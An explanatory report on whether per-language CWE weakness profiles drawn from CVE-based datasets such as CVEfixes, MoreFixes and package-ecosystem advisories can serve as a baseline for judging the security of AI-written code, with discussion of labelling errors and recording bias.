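# Using the CWE weakness mix of each programming language as a baseline for the security of AI-written code

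## What vulnerability records count, and what a baseline is for

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read a password or run commands on someone else's machine. The common mistakes differ by programming language. C programs tend to mishandle memory. PHP, a language for building web pages, is prone to cross-site scripting, where a page runs an attacker's script in the visitor's browser. JavaScript has prototype pollution, where an attacker alters a template that other objects in the program inherit from.

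AI coding assistants now write in all of these languages, and judging the security of their code requires a baseline, a figure to compare it with. Public vulnerability records could provide one, since they already show what tends to go wrong in each language. Whether they are suitable depends on what they count, which the history of one famous flaw helps explain.

### Heartbleed, from bug to label

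OpenSSL is a C library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It supports "heartbeat" messages, which confirm that a connection is alive. One computer sends a short piece of data and a number giving its length, and the other sends the same data back. Versions of OpenSSL from 2012 onwards did not check that the number matched the data's actual length. A sender could supply a few bytes, declare many thousands, and get back whatever lay next to the message in the other computer's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which sometimes included private encryption keys.

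Neel Mehta of Google Security discovered the bug, and Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller prepared a fix. Henson added it to OpenSSL's code in April 2014, in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. Programmers call a recorded change like this a commit, and one that repairs a known vulnerability is a vulnerability-fixing commit. The new code takes the declared length of the data and adds one byte for the message type, two for the length field and sixteen for padding. If the total is larger than the message that arrived, the program discards the message. Henson had to change two files because the same check was missing from OpenSSL's code for TLS, the standard encryption protocol of the web, and for DTLS, a related protocol.

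The public record of the flaw is CVE-2014-0160. Each CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record describes one vulnerability in one product and has its own identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, lists every CVE and adds details such as severity scores and weakness labels. NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* has a publication date of 7 April 2014, a short description, a link to Henson's commit and the label CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read". It has no field for the programming language, but readers can identify the language from the commit, which links the record to particular lines in particular files.

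The label comes from a different catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains. *Weaknesses*, a teaching page from the University of Bamberg, describes a CVE as a flaw in a real product and a CWE as the type of error behind it, which may recur in thousands of unrelated products.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) summarises the rules for counting CVEs. A vulnerability must be independently fixable and affect an identifiable codebase or component, and if the same type of bug appears in two separate products, each product gets its own CVE. Heartbleed's missing check was in two files of one product and got one CVE. A CVE count is therefore a count of reported flaws, which can differ a good deal from the number of faulty places in the code. Code that nobody has inspected adds nothing to the count, however many flaws it contains.

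### One flaw, several correct labels

MITRE announced version 5.0 of CWE, which contains 956 weaknesses, in October (*News & Events*, 2026). CWE is a hierarchy with four levels, from the most abstract to the most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. A single vulnerability can fit at more than one level, as Heartbleed does at three.

| Label | Level | Name |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-119 | Class | Improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer |
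| CWE-125 | Base | Out-of-bounds read |
| CWE-126 | Variant | Buffer over-read |

CWE-119 covers any reading or writing outside a buffer, the stretch of memory set aside for a piece of data. MITRE's *CWE-119* discourages using the category to label real vulnerabilities because it is so broad. CWE-125 covers only reading outside a buffer, and CWE-126 covers only reading past its end.

MITRE's *CWE-125* adds a fourth candidate. It includes Heartbleed among its examples and describes it as a chain, in which an inconsistent length (CWE-130) leads to the over-read (CWE-126). NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* describes a similar sequence, in which a missing check lets through a wrong size, the wrong size moves a pointer past the end of the buffer, and the copying step then reads memory it should not. An analyst could reasonably label the flaw by its first mistake or its last.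 NVD works from a simplified list of about 130 weaknesses, and the Bamberg page's copy of that list has CWE-119 and CWE-125 but neither CWE-126 nor CWE-130, so the label on the public record partly reflects which labels were available.

The number of vulnerabilities counted under a CWE depends on whether the narrower CWEs beneath it are included. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, improper privilege management. In that year's data, 219 CVEs carried this label, but the count would have been 633 if MITRE had rolled all the narrower labels up into it, as in earlier years. A comparison of AI-written code with a baseline therefore has to count both at the same level of the hierarchy. Otherwise, the AI code may appear to have an excess of CWE-125 only because the same mistakes are labelled CWE-119 in the baseline.

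Some labels are also wrong. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the database's labels, traces one error, in CVE-2022-1160, to an ambiguous term. The description mentions a "heap buffer overflow", which some people use to mean writing outside a buffer and others to mean reading or writing outside it. The record was labeled as an out-of-bounds write, and only the output of a memory-checking tool and the fixing commit show that the program was reading. CVE-2024-42477 had the correct label (CWE-125) at publication, but three days later NVD's analysis added CWE-401, a failure to release memory after use, which the evidence does not support. Errors like these shift vulnerabilities from one class to another, which is a problem when comparing classes.

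Some records may also have no label. NVD's staff aimed to analyse every CVE until April 2026, when, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST decided to add details only to those that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). The organisations that publish CVEs now supply more of the labels themselves. By MITRE's count, they did so for 67% of the records in its 2025 dataset, up from 53% a year earlier. This helps fill the gap, but it also means that more people are assigning labels, and they may do so differently.

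### Why a raw percentage needs a comparison

Suppose a scan of a large collection of AI-written files finds a weakness in 12% of them. Whether that is bad depends on what share of the files that people write for the same purposes contain a weakness. The assistant is doing rather well if the figure for people is 20%, but poorly if it is 5%.

Findings of this kind are common. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) identified 861 vulnerable files, containing 77 types of CWE, among public GitHub files credited to AI tools. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) had five language models write short C programs and found that about 48% of the programs compiled but contained a bug. The models dated from early 2024 and have long since been superseded, and the prompts came from a set designed to provoke bugs. Ji and colleagues call their result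 a rough upper bound. No human programmers attempted the same prompts, so we cannot tell from the 48% whether people would have done better.

Comparing AI-written code with human code helps only if both are in the same language. C lets a program compute a memory address and read what is there without automatically checking that the address lies inside the right buffer, while Python does check. MITRE notes that many languages that manage their own memory, such as Java and Perl, are not subject to buffer overflows, and Python belongs in the same group. Programs in these languages can still call native code, often written in C, where such errors are possible, but an ordinary Python script generally cannot contain an out-of-bounds read like Heartbleed.

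If an assistant writes mainly Python and a group of programmers writes mainly C, the assistant's code will have far fewer memory errors. This is true even if both are equally careless in each language, in which case the difference arises only because they use a different mix of languages. Adjusting a comparison to remove this effect is called standardisation.

Pooled figures can also hide real differences between languages. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written code using CodeQL, a tool that analyzes source code for weaknesses. The AI code had a lower alert rate overall, 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56, but a higher rate in C and about the same rate in C# and JavaScript. The overall figure would mislead someone choosing an assistant for a C project.

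### Shares and rates

A weakness profile is easy to confuse with a vulnerability rate. The profile gives the share of a language's recorded vulnerabilities in each CWE class, so the shares sum to one. The rate is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the amount of code, or the number of tasks, in which they could have occurred.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Two PHP projects have 100,000 lines each, and all their flaws are either cross-site scripting or SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

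| | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Profile | Rate per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 6 | 4 | 60% / 40% | 0.1 |
| Project B | 60 | 40 | 60% / 40% | 1.0 |

The profiles are identical, but Project B has ten times as many vulnerabilities. Suppose B's programmers then fix only the SQL injection flaws, all of them. The rate falls to 0.6 and the project is safer, but cross-site scripting rises from 60% of its profile to 100%. A reader who saw only the profile might think that cross-site scripting had become more common in B.

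CVE records give the number of vulnerabilities but not the total amount of code, because code without known vulnerabilities gets no record. On their own, they can show a profile, meaning the mix of weakness types, but not a vulnerability rate. Calculating a rate requires a separate measure of how much code there was.

### The proposal, and what exists so far

The proposal under study runs as follows. Start from mined vulnerability data, meaning datasets that researchers build automatically from CVE records, security advisories and fixing commits. Work out the weakness profile of each language. Weight those profiles by the languages in which the assistant wrote, which gives a single blended profile, and compare it with the weaknesses found in the assistant's code. If memory errors make up half of the recorded vulnerabilities in C and none of those in Python, an assistant that writes a fifth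 of its code in C and the rest in Python has an expected memory-error share of one tenth. A share well above that would suggest that the assistant is unusually prone to memory errors, or unusually good at avoiding everything else. (The sum also assumes that a thousand lines of C yield as many vulnerabilities as a thousand lines of Python, which is a claim about rates, and the profiles cannot support it.)

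A search in December 2026 turned up no study that does all of this. The closest idea in print is Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos's "vulnerability abundance", the share of all vulnerabilities in a body of software that belong to one CWE class. They argue that abundance must vary by language, because different languages allow different mistakes, but they do not measure it for each language. Their definition also includes undiscovered vulnerabilities, whereas a weakness profile can contain only recorded ones. The two therefore match only if people find and report about the same share of the flaws in every class, which there is little reason to expect.

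Other studies compare AI code with human code in the same language. They take the language into account, as the proposal does, but their baseline is a set of human samples instead of the public vulnerability record. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) covers Python, Java and C. In Java, 3.00% of the human samples were vulnerable, and all three language models did worse. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) also breaks the results down by weakness. In Python, the human code contained 2,243 instances of OS command injection (CWE-78), where an attacker's input reaches the operating system as a command, and ChatGPT's contained 13,419.

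Studies of AI-written code draw on three kinds of evidence, and "vulnerability" means something slightly different in each. A CVE record describes a flaw that someone found in a product and reported. A scanner alert marks a place where code matches a pattern that a static analysis tool, such as CodeQL or Semgrep, treats as dangerous, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. In an attack test, a tester runs a program and tries a specific attack, and each program that fails is counted. Heartbleed, for example, has one CVE record. A scanner with a suitable rule would probably have raised two alerts for it, one in each of the two files that contained the flaw, and an attack test on a single web server would have recorded one failure.

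## CVEfixes: how CVE records become data by language

Working out a weakness profile for each language requires matching the weakness labels in thousands of CVE records with the languages of the commits that fixed the flaws. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) presents a program that does this automatically and the dataset it produced. Several later datasets use much the same method, so they often lack the same flaws that CVEfixes drops during processing.

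### From a record to a row of data

The program starts by downloading every record in NVD, so it misses flaws that never received a CVE. For *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software* (2019), researchers at the software company SAP collected 624 publicly disclosed flaws in Java projects by hand, and 29 of them had no CVE. Flaws that developers fixed without telling anyone would add to the number without a CVE.

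Next, the program discards every record that has no link to a fix, which is by far the largest loss. Closed-source software disappears almost entirely, because its makers do not publish their code. Much open-source software is also lost because nobody added the link. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping NVD Records to Their VFCs*, found that only 6.7% of NVD records had a link to a code repository that NVD had tagged as a patch. Even after following the other links, searching six more security databases and scanning GitHub projects for likely fixes, they had matched 11.3% of 235,341 records to a fix.

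The link must also lead to GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, which host code. Just over 80% of the linked fixes were on these sites when Bhandari and colleagues built the dataset, nearly all of them on GitHub. The program skips the rest, which were on older hosting sites or projects' own servers.

The program then copies each project's repository, except for projects whose owners have since deleted, renamed or moved them. From each copy it extracts the files that the fixing commit changed, as they were before and after. It misses a few more flaws because the fixing commit exists only in somebody else's copy of the project. It also collects irrelevant code, since a commit that fixes a flaw may change tests, documentation or an unrelated feature at the same time. This is a serious problem for researchers who treat every changed function as vulnerable. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability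 Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such data, reports that fewer than 60% of the labels are accurate in some widely used collections. A weakness profile can avoid most of this problem by counting CVEs instead of functions.

The program identifies the language of each changed file using Guesslang, a classifier trained on more than a million source files. Guesslang recognises a little over 30 languages, so files in any other language are omitted or mislabelled. One fix can also involve several languages, for example when a developer repairs a C library and adds a test in Python. CVEfixes records the language of each file, so its users have to decide whether to count such a CVE under C, Python or both.

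Checking individual files is still much better than going by the project's main language. For *A Data-Mining Based Study of Security Vulnerability Types and their Mitigation* (2024), Antal, Mosolygó and colleagues searched the commit messages of programs in nine languages for CVE identifiers. In their JavaScript results, 6.45% of the flaws were buffer errors (CWE-119), which ordinary JavaScript code cannot contain. The figure for BitBake, a language for scripts that assemble Linux systems, was 21.40%. Most likely, these commits repaired or updated C code that the projects included.

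The last step is to attach NVD's CWE label. In the first release, 193 CVEs had a placeholder label meaning there was too little information to choose a class, and another 165 had the label "other". Together they make up about 7% of the dataset, and assigning them to a class in a profile would require analysing them again.

### A C profile is mostly a few projects

The first release of CVEfixes covers records published up to 9 June 2021. It has 5,365 CVEs from 1,754 projects, across 180 CWE types. Linux accounts for 973 of these, and the ten projects with the most CVEs account for 31.84%. The other 1,744 projects average about two each.

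Five of the top ten are written mainly in C:

| Project | What it does | CVEs | CWE types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 973 | 53 |
| ImageMagick | Converts and edits images | 157 | 27 |
| tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 89 | 4 |
| FFmpeg | Converts audio and video | 83 | 17 |
| php-src | Runs PHP programs | 60 | 17 |

A "C profile" from this data is therefore largely a profile of the Linux kernel and a handful of programs that read complicated files or network messages from untrusted sources. What a program does affects which mistakes its programmers can make. All 89 of tcpdump's CVEs fall into four CWE types, while Linux's CVEs span 53. If an AI assistant writes C for a thermostat, the code's weaknesses may differ from this profile more because of what the program does than because an AI wrote it.

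A researcher could check how much Linux affects the profile by removing it and recalculating, or by giving every project the same weight. With equal weights, however, a project with one CVE would count as much as Linux, even though its profile would be based on a single flaw.

Counting changed functions instead of CVEs produces a different imbalance. GeniXCMS, a PHP system for managing websites, is not among the ten projects with the most CVEs, but its fixes changed 14,235 functions. That is 28% of all the changed functions in the dataset and more than three times as many as Linux's fixes changed.

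### Larger datasets, and a different mix

The newest release of CVEfixes, version 1.0.8, covers records up to 23 July 2024 (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2024, *CVEfixes Dataset*). It has 11,873 CVEs from 4,249 projects, in 272 CWE types. These CVEs are roughly a twentieth of the records in NVD at the time.

*Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén, 2024) uses the 2024 CVEfixes data to train models that detect flaws. It breaks the data down by language, counting code entries. Each entry is one version of a piece of code, from before or after a fix.

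| Language | Code entries | From before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 174,928 | 82,999 |
| PHP | 28,257 | 4,758 |
| C and C++ | 20,060 | 8,299 |
| Java | 8,387 | 3,102 |
| Python | 7,568 | 2,775 |
| Go | 6,283 | 1,880 |

JavaScript has almost nine times as many entries as C and C++ together, but not necessarily nine times as many vulnerabilities. A single fix that replaces a large library can add thousands of entries, as in GeniXCMS. A profile requires the number of CVEs in each language. The published summaries of CVEfixes do not include this number, but users can get it by querying the database.

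Al Atiiq and colleagues argue that the small numbers for Go, Java and Python reflect how vulnerabilities are distributed in NVD, because CVEfixes covers 80% of the available fixes. But the 80% refers only to fixes that NVD links to. Most records have no such link, and the software behind them could have quite a different mix of languages.

In *MoreFixes*, Akhoundali, Nouri and colleagues (2024) recovered many of the flaws that CVEfixes discards. When a record has no direct link to a fix, their program finds the project using the product's name, its entry in a package registry or GitHub's own security advisories. A tool called Prospector then scores commits from around the date of the CVE. For example, a commit gets 64 points if its message includes the CVE's identifier and 8 if it changes a file named in the advisory. The program keeps commits that score at least 65. After checking 712 commits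 by hand, Akhoundali and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the links in the finished dataset were wrong.

This method found fixes for 26,617 CVEs in 6,945 projects. Linux accounts for 2,984 of these CVEs, and the top ten projects for about 25%, so the data is somewhat less concentrated than the first CVEfixes release. The data also covers languages that CVEfixes lacks, such as Kotlin and Dart. The newest version, *MoreFixes* (2026), has 33,573 CVEs from 7,621 projects and runs to 2 June 2026. Of the alternatives, CrossVul covers many languages but has only 5,138 CVEs, and Big-Vul is limited to C and C++.

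A larger dataset can also have a different weakness mix. The table compares the first CVEfixes release with the 2024 version of MoreFixes, with all languages pooled.

| Weakness | CVEfixes | MoreFixes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Buffer errors, general label (CWE-119) | 7.6% | 4.3% |
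| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 5.1% | 2.6% |

CVEfixes has about half as many out-of-bounds writes as out-of-bounds reads, while MoreFixes has slightly more writes than reads. MoreFixes covers later years and uses more methods to find fixes, and analysts may also have changed how they choose between the three memory labels. The totals aren't enough to separate these possible causes. If an AI assistant's code had equal numbers of out-of-bounds reads and writes, it would look unusual compared with CVEfixes but ordinary compared with MoreFixes.

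### How the recorded mix can differ from the true one

Missing vulnerabilities distort a profile when some classes lose a larger proportion than others. If every class lost 95% of its vulnerabilities, the shares would stay the same, apart from random variation.

Take all the mistakes of one class in the existing code of one language, and call their number *m*. A mistake contributes to that class in the profile only if someone finds it, someone reports it and it gets a CVE, the developers fix it in public, and an analyst gives it the correct label. Each stage has some chance of success for the mistakes that reach it. Multiplying the four chances gives *c*, the overall chance that a mistake of this class ends up correctly recorded. So:

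recorded number = *m* × *c*

recorded share = (*m* × *c*) ÷ (the sum of *m* × *c* over all classes)

If *c* is the same for every class, it cancels out and the recorded share equals the true share. Otherwise the profile is distorted. Suppose a language's code contains 1,000 out-of-bounds reads and 1,000 missing permission checks, and that 3% of the reads but only 1% of the missing checks reach the dataset. The profile is then based on 30 reads and 10 missing checks, a split of 75% to 25%, although the two mistakes are equally common. (The formula ignores flaws that arrive from other classes with the wrong label, which distort the shares further.)

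In a 2013 talk called *Buying into the Bias*, Steve Christey, who worked on the CVE list at MITRE, and Brian Martin, of the Open Source Vulnerability Database, described four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics. Researchers choose which products and flaws to look for (selection bias), and only some of what they find becomes public (publication bias). Databases differ in whether they count related flaws as one or several (abstraction bias), and analysts make errors when they assess flaws (measurement bias). The formula above does not account for abstraction bias, since it assumes that each mistake gets its own record.

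### Who looks for flaws, and who reports them

The chance of finding a flaw depends partly on the tools available. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. It suits memory errors in C, which often crash the program. It is less suited to finding a missing permission check, which usually shows a private page to the wrong person without causing a crash. Fuzzing is therefore likely to increase the recorded share of memory errors, even if programmers make no more of them.

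AI-assisted research is driving an increase in CVEs, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, which reports more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. These totals do not show which weakness classes grew fastest. If AI tools are better at finding missing bounds checks than flaws in permission rules, memory errors will make up a larger share of new records even if people write code the same way as before.

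A baseline that combines records from 2021 and 2026 therefore mixes the results of different search methods. The newer records probably also include more flaws in AI-written code, which is a problem if the baseline is meant to represent human programmers. Excluding records after an earlier cutoff date would reduce both problems but make the baseline less representative of current software.

Which flaws get CVEs depends on the organisations that issue them. The Linux kernel team, which began issuing its own in February 2024, assigns them broadly, on the grounds that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. Many other projects request a CVE only when they know that a flaw is a security problem. Security firms such as Patchstack and Wordfence issue CVEs for flaws in the thousands of plugins for WordPress, a PHP system for building websites. They have added many PHP flaws to the public record,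 including many cross-site scripting flaws. A PHP profile based on all CVEs would strongly reflect these firms' work on plugins.

CVEfixes may miss many flaws in WordPress plugins and the Linux kernel because it only finds a fix if the CVE record links to GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. WordPress's plugin directory stores code in Subversion, an older system for tracking changes, and the kernel team's records usually link to the project's own server. Two researchers who both use CVE data for PHP could therefore get quite different weakness profiles.

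Antal and colleagues found that smaller projects, and those focused on user interfaces, rarely mentioned CVEs in their commit messages, while large back-end projects and operating systems did so more often. This difference also affects MoreFixes, because Prospector gives so many points for a mention of the CVE identifier. It could favour some weakness classes over others, since operating systems are largely written in C and cross-site scripting tends to occur in user interfaces.

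### Which flaws get a label

A flaw with a public fix counts towards the right class only if its CWE label is correct. Some labels are wrong, and others are correct but not very informative. CWE-20, improper input validation, is the third most common type in the first CVEfixes release, with 382 CVEs. Many SQL injection flaws also involve unchecked input, so one analyst might use CWE-20 where another would use CWE-89. In MoreFixes, 2,271 entries have only a placeholder or the label "other".

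Since NIST changed its policy in April 2026, labelling has depended more on the product. NIST now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Critical software includes operating systems and web browsers, which contain a lot of C and C++. A flaw in a small Python library is less likely to qualify, so its label may have to come from whoever issued the CVE.

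NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog that had built up since early 2024. It has set aside the unanalysed records from before 1 March 2026, with no date for returning to them. It now reanalyses a record that has changed since it was labelled only when it knows of a change that affects its analysis, so an incorrect label is more likely to remain.

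The policy could also make fixes harder to find. NIST's added details include lists of affected products, and about a quarter of the links in MoreFixes came from product names. If new records lack those names, MoreFixes loses one way to find the project and therefore its language.

Efforts to improve the data are under way. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) describe an October 2025 workshop where the organisations that issue CVEs discussed how to choose CWE labels. In August 2026, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising NVD, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a plan for better CVE records the following month. Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) reports that some experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released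 the figures it would use to measure progress. Better labels on new records would help future profiles, but older records would still need correcting.

### Can biased data still rank weaknesses?

One reply to Christey and Martin is that a large dataset, even a biased one, can show which weaknesses are most common in a language. Antal and colleagues take a similar view of their small study. They accept that their figures may not be fully representative, but call them a good reference point that more data would make more precise.

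Collecting more records in the same way reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for some types of flaw being more likely to be recorded than others. The C results in that study are 50%, 25% and 25%, which suggests that they rest on very few flaws, so more data would make them more reliable. But if out-of-bounds reads are three times as likely as missing permission checks to reach the dataset, they will still be overrepresented in a dataset ten times the size.

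A large gap between two classes can protect their ranking from recording bias. MoreFixes has 3,479 CVEs for cross-site scripting and 795 for SQL injection, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. SQL injection could be the more common mistake only if a cross-site scripting flaw were more than 4.4 times as likely to be recorded as an SQL injection flaw, which is possible but would take a strong bias. Out-of-bounds writes lead reads by only 1,471 to 1,333, so a difference of a little over 10% in the chances of being recorded would be enough to reverse their order. The same test works within a single language, once someone has counted its CVEs in each class.

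A baseline for AI-written code has to supply an expected share for each weakness class, not just a ranking. Cross-site scripting makes up 13.1% of MoreFixes. If these flaws were twice as likely to be recorded as other flaws, their true share would be about 7%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 23%. Cross-site scripting would be the most common named weakness in both cases. But an assistant whose flaws were 13% cross-site scripting would have nearly twice the expected share in the first case and little more than half of it in the second.

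## The weakness mix of nine package ecosystems

CVEfixes and MoreFixes identify a flaw's language from the files that its fix changed. Security advisories for software packages offer a quicker way to identify it. A package is reusable code that programmers download through a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Composer for PHP, Maven for Java or Crates for Rust. The packages that share a manager form an ecosystem, and most of them are for the same language, so a researcher can count an advisory about an npm package under JavaScript without looking at the code.

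In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) measured the weakness mix of nine package ecosystems. They combined advisories reviewed by GitHub's staff with the database of Snyk, a security company, from 2017 to January 2025. When both sources described the same flaw, they kept Snyk's version. Removing 6,391 duplicates left 31,267 reports about 14,675 packages. They also dropped 6,770 reports with labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits, such as CWE-20 and CWE-200. The counts for the nine ecosystems add up to 31,267 only if they include those 6,770 reports, so the weakness counts are probably based on about 24,500 reports.

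The table gives the number of labels in seven of the nine ecosystems, all except NuGet (for .NET) and RubyGems. One report can have several labels.

| Weakness | C/C++ | PHP | Rust | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 18 | 1,208 | 20 | 141 | 728 | 589 | 344 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 15 | 130 | 34 | 175 | 259 | 571 | 187 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2 | 237 | 2 | 62 | 68 | 44 | 60 |
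| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 0 | 90 | 9 | 2 | 258 | 12 | 93 |
| Prototype pollution (CWE-1321) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 561 | 3 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 135 | 0 | 78 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 126 | 1 | 36 | 16 | 13 | 22 | 36 |
| Embedded malicious code (CWE-506) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 3,893 | 518 |

In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name that points outside the folder the program is supposed to share. Java has more of these flaws than Python, but it also has about 50% more reports overall, so counts are better compared within a column than across columns. The C/C++ column needs particular care because these languages have no common package manager, and all 1,719 of their reports come from Snyk and cover just 383 packages.

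### Mistakes that the language makes possible

Three of the rows cluster because of how the languages work. A C program allocates memory and later frees it. Any pointer to that memory still holds the old address, and if the program uses the pointer again, it reads or overwrites whatever is there now. This is called a use after free, and an attacker who can influence what occupies the memory may be able to take over the program. Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and PHP free memory automatically, and only once nothing in the program refers to it.

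Rust has 78 of these labels, the second-highest count, even though its compiler also prevents the mistake by rejecting code in which a reference could outlast the data it points to. Programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks in sections of code marked "unsafe", and they have to use such sections to call a C library. A baseline for Rust therefore depends heavily on how much unsafe code the packages contain, and an AI assistant that writes only safe Rust has few chances to make this mistake.

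Prototype pollution is possible because most JavaScript objects inherit default properties from one shared object, the prototype, which a program can reach through a field called `__proto__`. If a website copies every field of a user's submitted settings into an object, a user who submits a field named `__proto__` may change the prototype. If that change adds `isAdmin: true`, every object without its own `isAdmin` field appears to belong to an administrator. In Python and Java, copying fields from one dictionary to another does not normally change anything that other objects inherit from. Maven also distributes JavaScript libraries repackaged for Java websites, which probably accounts for most of the 40 prototype pollution labels in Java.

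The risk of unsafe deserialisation depends on each language's standard tools. Serialising an object turns it into bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialising rebuilds it. Java's built-in format specifies each object's class, and rebuilding the object can run code in that class. Python's pickle format can include an instruction to call a function, so loading an attacker's file can run a command directly. PHP's built-in function also creates objects of whatever class the data specifies. JavaScript programmers mostly use JSON, which holds only text, numbers, lists and simple objects, and Go programmers usually choose in advance what type of object to fill. C has no built-in equivalent and no labels in this row.

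These explanations cover what can easily go wrong in a language, but they do not predict how often it will. For example, Java and Python both have a dangerous built-in format, but Java has 258 labels and Python has 93. Java's larger number of reports does not fully explain that gap.

### What happens when malicious packages are removed

CWE-506 marks packages that attackers published to harm whoever installs them, while every other row counts mistakes. Attackers give some of these packages names that a hurried programmer might type by accident, such as "lodahs" for the popular JavaScript library lodash or "tensoflow" for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They give others the same name as a company's private package, hoping that the company's computers will download the public one instead.

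Malicious packages make up 48.58% of npm's labels and 13.92% of PyPI's. Dividing the number of malicious packages by these percentages gives the total number of labels in each ecosystem, which can then be used to calculate the effect on cross-site scripting.

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 3,893 | 518 |
| All labels | 3,893 ÷ 0.4858 ≈ 8,014 | 518 ÷ 0.1392 ≈ 3,721 |
| Labels without malicious packages | 4,121 | 3,203 |
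| Cross-site scripting | 589 | 344 |
| Share of all labels | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Share without malicious packages | 14.3% | 10.7% |

Cross-site scripting looks more typical of Python than of JavaScript when malicious packages are included, but the order reverses when they are excluded. This happens because excluding them removes nearly half of npm's labels and only about a seventh of PyPI's, while the number of cross-site scripting flaws stays the same.

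Including malicious packages also makes npm's weaknesses appear more concentrated. Two classes then cover more than half of its labels, compared with five when those packages are excluded: cross-site scripting, path traversal, prototype pollution and two kinds of command injection.

The weakness mix without malicious packages is the sensible baseline for judging code that an assistant writes. An assistant might be tricked into installing a malicious package, but that is a different failure from writing vulnerable code. Akhavani and colleagues also leave these packages out when they calculate the number of vulnerabilities per affected package, though their headline percentages include them.

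The size of the distortion also depends on the source and the date. When GitHub began to publish malware advisories, it explained that malware does not qualify for the usual CVE assignment process (GitHub, 2022). Datasets built from CVE records, such as CVEfixes, therefore contain very little malware. One exception is node-ipc, a JavaScript package with more than 600,000 weekly downloads. In March 2022 its maintainer added code that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus, and this did get a CVE.

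GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 13,404 malware advisories by the end of 2024, three times the 4,456 malicious packages that Akhavani and colleagues found. They collected only GitHub's reviewed advisories, which GitHub counts separately from malware, so most of their malicious packages probably came from Snyk. GitHub's malware advisories covered only npm at that time. If all 13,404 replaced npm's 3,893 malicious packages in the table, malicious packages would make up 76% of npm's labels, and cross-site scripting's share would fall to 3.4%.

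PyPI's figure is likely to change as well. GitHub's database now imports advisories from a shared collection that covers PyPI and other ecosystems, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026). GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* puts the total at eight ecosystems. Even a single attack can affect the figure. In March 2024, attackers published nearly 200 packages with misspelled names on PyPI in one day, more than a third as many as the 518 malicious packages the study found there over eight years.

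### C code inside Python packages

Python's 36 out-of-bounds reads most likely lie in native code that its packages load. *Unsafe Impedance* (2024), a paper on safe languages, treats Python as secure by default only when a program loads no unsafe native code. Out-of-bounds reads, use after free and three labels for writing or copying outside a buffer (CWE-120, CWE-122 and CWE-787) together account for 107 labels, or about 3.3% of PyPI's total when malicious packages are excluded.

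A flaw in TensorFlow shows how such errors get into the Python column. Its entry in OSV, a database that collects advisories in a common format, is *GHSA-c45w-2wxr-pp53* (2021), which lists PyPI as the ecosystem and CWE-125 as the weakness. The flaw is in C++ code that converts compactly stored numbers back to ordinary ones, using a minimum and a maximum for each slice of the data. The code goes through the lists of minimums and maximums together without checking that they are the same length. The advisory includes a short Python script that supplies one minimum and five maximums, which can make the program read past the end of the shorter list.

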